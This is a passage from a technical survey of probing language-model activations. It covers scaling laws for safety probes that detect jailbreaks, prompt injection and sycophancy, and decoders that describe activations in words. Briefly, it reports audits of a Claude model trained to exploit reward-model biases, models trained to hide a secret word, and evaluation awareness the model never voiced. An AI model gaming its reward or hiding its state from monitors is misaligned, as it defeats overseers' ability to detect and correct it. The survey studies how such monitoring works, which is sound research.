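Probes usually score higher on larger models and with more labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found both trends regular enough to express as formulas. It is less clear what the trend with size means, because three quantities tend to grow together: the number of parameters in the model, the width of its activations (how many components each one has), and the number of weights in the probe. A linear probe for two labels has one weight per component, so a wider model automatically gets a larger probe. These are the figures for Qwen2.5, a family of open language models:

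| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Width | Weights in a probe of one layer | Weights in a probe of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.49 | 24 | 896 | 896 | 21,504 |
| 1.5B | 1.54 | 28 | 1,536 | 1,536 | 43,008 |
| 3B | 3.09 | 36 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 73,728 |
| 7B | 7.62 | 28 | 3,584 | 3,584 | 100,352 |
| 14B | 14.77 | 48 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 245,760 |
| 32B | 32.76 | 64 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 327,680 |
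| 72B | 72.71 | 80 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 655,360 |

Wu and Wei found that larger models needed fewer labels. We might expect them to need more, because by Cover's count a probe on wider activations can fit more arbitrary labellings.

### Six datasets and twenty models

Researchers had already found formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a language model's training loss to its size and the amount of text it learns from. Wu and Wei looked for similar laws for probes, so that a company could predict how well a monitor would work on a new model.

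Publicly available safety datasets were too easy for this. On each of the 14 they could check, a word-count classifier had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of them, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with only 32 labels, which left little room for improvement. They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labelled training examples.

The truth dataset pairs true statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", with false versions, such as the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes such a claim, the assistant agrees, and the label is whether the claim is false. The policy dataset shows a piece of content and a rule that the content either follows or breaks. The general-harm dataset pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that share most of their words. The last two datasets place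 these requests inside jailbreak prompts or inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

Wu and Wei probed 20 base models from five families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further to act as assistants. Wu and Wei used two types of linear probe. One reads a single layer at the last token, and the other reads every layer at every token and takes the highest token score after smoothing. They trained each probe with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and tested it on 36,000 held-out examples. They report probe error, which is 1 minus the AUROC, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

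### How the error falls with model size

With a million labels, the error follows a power law in the number of parameters N, measured in billions:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For the all-layer probe on truth in Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. The measured error falls from 0.18 in the 0.5B model to 0.056 in the 72B model, and every model's error is within 0.012 of the formula's prediction. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the error by about 0.86, so halving the error takes more than twenty times as many parameters.

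A power law of this kind never levels off. Wu and Wei also fitted two formulas that allow for a minimum error that would remain however much the size or number of labels increased. On all six tasks, the fitted minimum was at most 0.002. These results show no sign of a limit up to 72 billion parameters, but an error of 0.056 is too far from zero to rule one out.

### How the error falls with labels

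The second formula adds the number of labels D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the error is 0.5. It falls towards E(N) as labels are added, and is halfway there when the number of labels, D, is B/√N. For the all-layer probe on truth in Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400.

The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters, so √N is 2.76 and E(N) is about 0.095. With 1,000 labels, B/(B + D√N) is 3,400/(3,400 + 2,760), or 0.55, and the predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.55 = 0.32. The predicted error is 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. The first tenfold increase in labels lowers the predicted error by 0.18, and the second lowers it by 0.04.

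The real probe on the 7B model did worse than the formula predicts. It needed about 16,000 labels, twice the predicted number, to reach an error of 0.15, and it didn't reach 0.10 even with a million. The formula summarizes the Qwen2.5 family well, but it can be far off for a single model. Over all 70 combinations of model and label count, its predictions were typically off by 0.030 (root mean square) and at most by 0.115.

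The formula depends on labels and size only through D√N, so a model with four times as many parameters needs half as many labels to get the same fraction of the way to its own minimum. The square root is partly a convenient choice. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent of N separately for each family, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 for the all-layer probe on truth, and from 0.50 to 1.48 for the last-token probe.

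### Families, tasks and probes

The constants vary considerably between model families. For the all-layer probe on truth, doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 140 labels to get halfway to its minimum error under the Qwen3.5 fit, and about 1,200 under the Qwen2.5 fit.

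Some of these slopes are uncertain because the families contain few sizes. Wu and Wei checked this by fitting the law to parts of the Qwen2.5 family. Pairs of neighbouring sizes gave values of α between −0.08 and 0.57, so the fit to one pair suggested that larger models are worse. The estimates became stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest. The largest Ministral-3 model is 3.6 times the size of the smallest, and OLMo-3 has only two sizes.

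The tasks differ even more. These are the results for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5:

| Task | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | Labels for an error of 0.15, 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 3,200 | 330 | 36 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 210,000 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Truth | 0.86 | Not reached | 16,000 | 790 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | Not reached | 61,000 | 1,400 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 30,000 | 1,600 | 79 |
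| Policy violation | 0.89 | Not reached | 11,000 | 2,800 |

On the 7B model, a few hundred labels are enough for a probe to recognise a harmful request at this level, but recognising one inside a jailbreak takes about 180 times as many. The number of labels that worked for one property is therefore a poor guide to how many another will need. The rows for truth and sycophancy aren't directly comparable, because the sycophancy dataset uses only facts that a small Qwen2.5 model judged correctly.

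The better probe depends on the number of labels. On Qwen2.5-72B with 32 labels, the last-token probe's AUROC for truth is 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. The all-layer probe overtakes it at about 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 30,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe leads by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models.

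Making the last-token probe nonlinear didn't help. Across 13 models, adding a hidden layer with 256 units changed the AUROC for truth by an average of −0.001, even with a million training labels. A linear probe already seems to extract nearly all the information about truth available in the activations at that token.

The choice of layer mattered more. In every Qwen2.5 model, the best single layer for truth was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. With 100,000 labels, using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 in the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 in the 72B model. Always reading the last layer could therefore exaggerate the advantage of large models.

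### Predicting a larger model

Wu and Wei tested whether the laws can forecast by fitting them to the smallest models in a family and predicting the error for the next size up. With the largest number of labels, the predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Over whole learning curves, only 47% of predictions were within 0.02.

An error of 0.02 is also large when the quantity itself is around 0.05. With the most labels, 72% of the predictions came within 25% of the measured error, compared with 49% when assuming that the next model would do as well as the last one. The laws had a clearer advantage when predicting the error of much larger models. When fitted to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, they predicted the error of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no change from the 3B model.

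The laws can also help decide whether to collect more labels or move to a larger model. To reach an error of 0.13 on truth, they predict that the 7B model needs 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of labels gives a slightly smaller product for the 14B model, which matched the measurements. In 45 comparisons where one option's product was at least twice the other's, the laws correctly predicted the smaller one 33 times. The best simple rule, which is to move to a larger model once the current learning curve has flattened, was right 26 times. In practice, a monitor has to read whichever model a company has deployed, so there is rarely a choice of model. The product is also the wrong measure if each label requires an expert's time.

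A more serious limitation is that the laws were fitted to base models, while deployed models have usually had further training. Wu and Wei applied the last-token probe to the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. With 100,000 labels, the error for truth was between 0.60 and 0.87 times that of the base models. The laws predicted too high an error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. Size still had a similar effect (α was 0.30, against 0.27 for the base models), so the form of the law seems to hold for these models too, but the constants must be refitted.

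Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so it is also unclear whether to measure their size by total or active parameters. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, had an error of 0.044. The law for its family predicts 0.028 from the total parameter count and 0.089 from the active count.

### Other properties, other trends

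Not every property follows a smooth curve. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) probed 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters to test whether they separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Their simple probe uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups as its direction, with no further fitting. They computed this direction from 1,600 sentences taken from research papers and a textbook on syntax, then tested it on 67 datasets from a separate benchmark, each covering one kind of error. They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy exceeded that of shuffled-label probes significantly and by at least five percentage points.

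The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. In a further experiment, Li and Kim computed the direction from one dataset at a time and tested it on 40 datasets. Model size accounted for 59% of the variation between models in how often this worked at the end of a sentence. The rest presumably reflects differences in design and training data, since the 25 models come from five families. All the activations came from the last layer, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage. The success rate also depends on a cut-off, so a small gain in accuracy on many datasets could raise it sharply.

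Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found something closer to a threshold in model size. Each of their prompts assigns tasks to several names, adds some distracting text and then asks for the task of one name. A linear probe tries to read that task from a middle layer. With six tasks in the prompt, a random guess is right 16.7% of the time. The probe's final accuracy was close to this in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but reached 65–71% in those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. A second family, OLMo-2, showed no gain with size. The probe's final accuracy was 2.33 times the baseline for the 1B model and 1.58 times for the 13B model. Ravulapalli and Chadha treat these results as descriptive because the code that produced them is missing.

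A trend with size can also come from the labels. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych tested whether activations show that a model is about to recall a fact correctly. They labelled a fact "known" if most of the correct tokens were among the model's top 500 predictions, and "forgotten" if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. Each model therefore has its own labels. These are the test results for Pythia:

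| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of the baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

The data from Tamoyan and colleagues support a big improvement in the probe's performance between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, followed by a plateau. From 1.4 billion to 12 billion, the probe's accuracy falls and its AUROC hardly changes. They plot the gain over the baseline, which grows steadily with size, and take it as a sign that larger models develop more robust representations. But above 1.4 billion parameters, the gain grows because larger models know more of the facts, which makes the two labels more balanced and the baseline easier to beat.

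### A better representation or a wider one?

A probe could do better on a larger model because the model represents the property better, or because wider activations give the probe more dimensions to use. The second possibility is serious because, in the earlier result on random features, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the width. Since 1/d is itself a power law, a power law in model size isn't evidence that larger models have learned more.

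However, random features are unlikely to explain the trend for truth, because an untrained network contains no information about facts such as Bruce Darnell's military service. Wu and Wei also kept all statements of one kind, such as those about birthplaces, on the same side of the train–test split, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning typical answers. A probe's accuracy on an untrained network should therefore stay close to chance, however wide the network is. The argument is weaker for harmful requests, where the answer depends on words in the prompt. Wu and Wei report no probes on untrained copies of their models and ran no control tasks, so we can't tell how much of the trend for harm an untrained network would reproduce.

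Greater width could also make a trained model easier to probe, because features in superposition interfere less with a linear probe when there are more dimensions. A fact might then be easier to read from a larger model even if that model holds no more information about it than a smaller one does. The larger model's representation would be better for a linear probe, but whether to call it better overall is partly a matter of definition.

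The best available way to hold width fixed is to follow one model through its training. Wu and Wei did this for OLMo-3 with the last-token probe and a million labels. In the 7B model, the error for truth fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released version. In the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a similar rise in accuracy during training in the three larger Pythia models. Width can't explain these improvements because it stayed the same, so training matters a great deal. But these results don't show how much of the difference between a small and a large finished model is due to width.

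The 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models both have a width of 5,120, which allows a direct comparison. Wu and Wei list how many labels the all-layer probe needed to reach several levels of error. At the strictest level that both models reached, the 32B model needed fewer labels on all six tasks, for example 2,700 against 20,000 on sycophancy. So size seems to help even at a constant width, though the comparison isn't perfect, because the 32B model has more layers and so gives this probe a third more weights. At more lenient levels on truth, however, the 32B model needed more labels. With the last-token probe, the two models needed almost the same number of labels, 65 and 63, to get halfway to their minimum error.

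Across all five families, Wu and Wei predicted the all-layer probe's error from different measures of model size, leaving out one model at a time. Over the six tasks, width predicted the error about as well as the number of parameters, with typical misses in the logarithm of the error of 0.219 for width and 0.216 for parameters. For truth alone, width did better, with a typical miss of 0.156 against 0.187 for parameters. Depth predicted the error less well in both cases. Width and parameters grow together so closely that researchers can't separate their effects with data like these.

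### How much of the width a probe needs

Researchers can keep the size of the probe constant by reducing every activation to the same number of components, usually the leading principal components. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this with seven models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, probing for concepts such as ambition and envy. They computed the components from sentences chosen without regard to the concept, so this step didn't use the labels. Probes with fewer than 80 weights were still accurate, although activations in Llama-3-8B, for example, have 4,096 dimensions.

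Two other studies support the same conclusion. When Kazei varied the number of principal components from 4 to 64 in Qwen3-1.7B, the probes' best accuracy changed by no more than five percentage points. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports almost the same AUROC from 64 components as from full activations, using a probe based on the difference between two averages. If 64 directions are enough for such properties, it is hard to attribute a large model's advantage to the thousands of extra weights in its probe. But each principal component is a weighted sum of all the activation's original components, so this method makes the probes the same size and leaves the networks at different sizes. Applying it to every model size in a family would take little compute and would test whether the trend holds when all the probes have the same number of weights.

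Extra width can even be a burden. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analysed a simple model of the whole process, in which principal components come from unlabelled data and a linear regression then learns from n labels using the first m of them. When m is smaller than n and the regression has no penalty on large weights, noise adds an error proportional to

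m / (n − m)

With 1,000 labels, this factor is 0.07 for 64 components and 9 for 900. Dropping components reduces the noise but may also discard part of the signal. Njaradi and colleagues show that strong compression is best when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce. With little unlabelled data, the leading components are less reliable, so keeping more of them works better.

A penalty on large weights reduces this effect, and Wu and Wei used one for their last-token probe. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the number of weights in this probe rose from 896 to 8,192, while the number of labels needed to get halfway to the minimum error on truth fell from 1,788 to 15. Even with the penalty, something about the larger models' activations must more than make up for the extra weights. In larger models, true and false statements may differ more along the directions in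 which activations vary most, which a probe can learn from few examples, but Wu and Wei did not measure this.

### Easier to read, but a smaller share

Kutluozen and colleagues found that in image models, one measure can rise with model size while another falls. They compared three sizes of DINOv3 on their drawings of people and animals. From the smallest, S/16, to the largest, L/16, the forward R² for reading the positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

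So a linear probe predicts the positions more accurately from the larger model, although they account for a third less of its variance than of the smaller model's. This makes sense if larger models also represent many other aspects of a picture. Part of the drop could also arise because these scores aren't divided by the ceiling on reverse R², which may differ between the models. Either way, a higher probe score on a larger model doesn't mean that the property is more prominent in it.

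At all three sizes, the trained model still had a higher reverse R² on these drawings than an untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how quickly the trained models' lead in forward R² shrinks as width grows. That measurement would show how much of a rise in probe score can come from width alone.

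## Decoders that describe activations in words

The MLP probes described so far have at most a few million weights. Some researchers now decode activations with a language model, which has billions. This decoder, known as a verbalizer, takes an activation from a target model and describes it in words or answers a question about it. Unlike a probe, it can suggest properties that nobody had thought to test.

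### How a verbalizer reads an activation

To make a verbalizer, researchers give a language model a prompt that contains a placeholder token and might end with "The name of the city is". They insert an activation from the target model at the placeholder's position, either at the input or in a later layer. The language model processes the activation like any other token's vector and continues the prompt.

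Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, usually describe a target model's activations in words using a copy of that model with no further training. LatentQA, from the same year, trains a second model to answer questions about the target's behaviour from its activations. To create the training data, LatentQA gives the target a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saves its activations during a conversation.

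Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no classification questions and the task of predicting the words before or after an activation. Their oracle adds the target's activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target. The verbalizer V describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

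E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

They first train both parts on Claude's summaries of the input text, after which the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

### Why the capacity problem returns

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe could learn the task from its training labels, but a verbalizer has learned a lot about the world before it receives any activation. If we give it an activation from a text about the Eiffel Tower and ask which country the tower is in, it can recognise the tower and answer "France" from its own knowledge, even if the target model hasn't learned where the tower is. Random labels wouldn't reveal this, because knowing real facts doesn't help to predict random labels.

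The verbalizer can also recover the words around the activation and answer from those, which researchers call text inversion. As we saw, the activations at one layer can be enough to recover a whole prompt. An activation oracle is also trained to do this, with about 600,000 training examples in which the task is to produce nearby text.

### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They began with an earlier verbalizer benchmark, which asks for facts such as the currency of the United States. Llama 3.1 8B was both the target model and the verbalizer. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations.

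With Llama, the verbalizer trained on LatentQA averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact, the same as the text-only baseline, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer averaged 0.61, the baseline 0.68 and Patchscopes 0.27. The Llama verbalizer beat the baseline on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76), but access to the activations may not be the reason. LatentQA training teaches a model to answer briefly, which could have helped because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

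The scoring was lenient for Patchscopes, which got one attempt for every layer of the verbalizer and passed if any attempt contained the answer. With a single attempt from one source layer, it averaged about 0.1.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations retained enough of the text to produce these scores. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama that read only the reconstructed text also averaged 0.64 on the benchmark. With text reconstructed from a single activation, the best average was about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. The benchmark therefore can't rule out that verbalizers work by inversion, though these results don't show that they do.

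### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a home country and a favourite food. They trained the target on biographies of these people, then gave it prompts that contained a name but none of the attributes. In one dataset the attributes suited the names, in another they shuffled the attributes, and in a third they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

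| What the target learned | What the verbalizer learned | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | Nothing about these people | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled attributes | Nothing about these people | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Made-up attributes | Nothing about these people | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made-up attributes | The same made-up attributes | 0.24 | 0.35 | – |
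| Nothing about these people | Made-up attributes | 0.27 | 0.37 | – |

When the verbalizers were given activations from the model that had learned shuffled facts, their answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. The answers were evidently guesses based on the names.

The last two rows show that once the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts, its answers didn't depend on what the target knew. It did no better when the target also knew the facts than when the target had never heard of these people. Some of its accuracy may come from knowing the possible answers instead of the individual people, because the larger dataset used for this training had at most ten values per attribute.

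The zeros in the third row are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the attributes. A linear probe on the larger dataset averaged only 0.25.

A fair control therefore needs a fact that the target model holds and that neither the input text nor the decoder can supply. Researchers also need separate evidence that the activations contain the fact, or they can't learn much when the decoder fails to report it. Finally, they should run the same decoder on activations from a model that lacks the fact and check that the decoder's answers change.

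### Activation oracles under similar controls

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran a version of the shuffled test with 100 invented people. They trained each oracle on the original model, so it had never seen the facts, and the input was just "My name is" followed by a name. The oracles for three open models were about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for untrained patching. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35% accurate, and its accuracy differed little between versions of the training data.

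The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of ordinary questions about these people, so they had learned the facts. Some of the oracle's lead could come from better guessing, because a model trained to answer questions is more likely to name a popular food. Running the same oracle on activations from the original model would measure how much guessing contributes.

A cleaner test uses models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word is in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. Across 20 such models, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three secret-word models built on one base model, and applied that base model's verbalizer unchanged. The verbalizer gave a different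 answer for each model, which text inversion can't explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and recovered the word for most of the models tested.

These experiments are good evidence that verbalizers can read some information from activations. They don't show how often verbalizers do so in ordinary use, because fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour may leave an unusually clear trace.

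The results are worse on tasks closer to real audits. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested released oracles on Qwen3 models in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They gave a model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and found 54 neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" in its reasoning. They compared the oracle's answers for the same phrase when the problem was complete and when it wasn't. The answers agreed in 53 of 54 cases, and the oracle never identified the missing fact. A probe on the same activations would show whether they contained this information.

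When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle gave "10" and "12" for every problem, even when the answer was −8369. On topics that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, it sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them, so it could evidently answer from its own knowledge. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

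The oracle did better when the researchers added a small "pirate" vector to the model's activations. At low strength, the vector hardly changed the model's text, and a language model reading that text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did.

A decoder can fail even when the information is present. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle trained on top of a secret-word model rarely recovers that model's own word. The oracle's weights have learned the word, but it probably fails because it starts from weights trained to avoid saying it.

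The wording of the question also matters. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used activations that already included the model's stated choice between walking and driving. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". The paper concludes that a negative result needs a positive control for each wording. But guessing between two options would get 8 cases right on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten, so this improvement isn't strong evidence that the second question worked.

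In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful in training. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

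They also found that repeated sampling helps identify errors. On a secret-word task, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in only 19.4% of cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement over twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. Agreement is less useful when a decoder has a consistent bias, as with the repeated "10" and "12".

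### Whether reconstruction answers the objection

An autoencoder tests its descriptions by having the reconstructor recover the activation from them, so a description that contained only general knowledge unrelated to the activation would fail. But good reconstruction doesn't rule out text inversion, in which the verbalizer simply reproduces the input text. The target model computed the activation from that text, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the same layers, so it could learn to recompute the activation almost perfectly.

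Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, which is shorter than the training contexts, so the verbalizer can't copy a whole context. It still sometimes quotes sentences from the input.

They tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers. On one, text classification, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% during training. They concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks, and they use the tasks only to compare autoencoders with each other. They also checked for a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

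In another test, they edited a description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the target's activation. Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". After they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, editing a description of which numbers earned a reward shifted the model's choice of numbers more than a random vector did.

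These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the target, but they provide less support for the rest of a description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation but be wrong about what the activation does. For example, "this state responds to words like 'sorry'" may be enough to reconstruct an activation. Adding "because the model is softening bad news" then improves the score only if it makes the reconstruction more accurate, whether or not the explanation is true.

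The same objection applies to Anthropic's test for evaluation awareness, in which the descriptions suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. Such descriptions appeared in 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, but the rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way.

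In a final test, an auditing agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit biases in the model that scored its answers. With an autoencoder, the agent could discover this motive without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about those biases and may have described them from its own knowledge. That is a problem for the claim that the activations revealed the motive, though not for an auditor who only wants to find it. The relevant descriptions did appear mostly at one token, which suggests that the activation there at least prompted them.

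### How many of the claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false statements about the input. Claims are more reliable when they describe general themes rather than details, or when they recur at several tokens. Deleting a true claim worsens reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

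Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. A judge that read only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, so some unsupported claims may be correct predictions of what comes next.

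Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three models and found that unsupported and contradicted claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate in its own models. The descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues tested this by giving a judge either the right description or the description of a similar text with a different answer. Early in training, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the other one. A few hundred training steps later, the ratio was between about three and eleven.

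Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in a released autoencoder's descriptions and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the method also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to encode the topic. Still, the result suggests that reconstruction depends mostly on the general meaning of the descriptions.

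Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts were known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false word helped the reconstructor recover the activation. A separately trained reconstructor got little help from these false words but could still use the true claims. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is therefore a useful check, and is stricter than paraphrasing.

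### Comparisons with a reader of the text

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds the text baseline that the original evaluations lacked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its activations than when it read the text itself.

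The autoencoder evidently helps Qwen3-8B produce information that it doesn't produce when prompted directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the text already contained that information. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training made the descriptions less useful for identifying a book's period, even as reconstruction kept improving. A better reconstruction score therefore doesn't reliably indicate a more useful description.

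It is harder to tell whether verbalizers help explain a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected cases where a model did something unexpected and tested what happened when they edited the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model was wrong in only one of 30 attempts.

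They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, an autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation into a small set of learned features) than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from two other companies. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An activation may also contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

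When labels are available, a simple probe may still be the better choice. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracles further on the chain-of-thought tasks from Ivanova and colleagues, and the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes.

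## Whether the readout transfers and the model uses it

A probe can pass the controls described so far and still mislead. It may have learned a cue that was only correlated with the property in its training data, so that it fails on new kinds of data where that correlation doesn't hold. It may also read a property that the model doesn't use.

### How a truth probe can reverse

Take sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models have one direction for t and another for the product tp. In these sentences, tp is 1 whenever the city lies in the country named, whatever the sentence claims about them. A probe that gives the two directions weights α and β has the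 score

αt + βtp = (α + βp)t

The probe's score on affirmative sentences is (α + β)t, so a training set without negation doesn't determine how the weight is divided between the two directions. On negated sentences the score is (α − β)t, so if β is larger than α, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, observed this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. At layer 7, the direction for tp explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the direction for t about 10%. The two shares were equal at layer 12, and t dominated in the middle layers, where the probes also transferred well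 to negated sentences.

A classifier that reads only the text can reverse in the same way, so it is a useful baseline for transfer. Garg trained one on statements that one number is larger than another, and it scored 0.00 on statements that one number is smaller. Published probes scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter version, so the smaller model's probe may have relied on much the same cue. The cue no longer helped when the training data included both "larger" and "smaller". The text classifier then scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translation, while both probes scored 0.97, which is strong evidence that the probes read more than wording.

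### Truth and deception on unseen datasets

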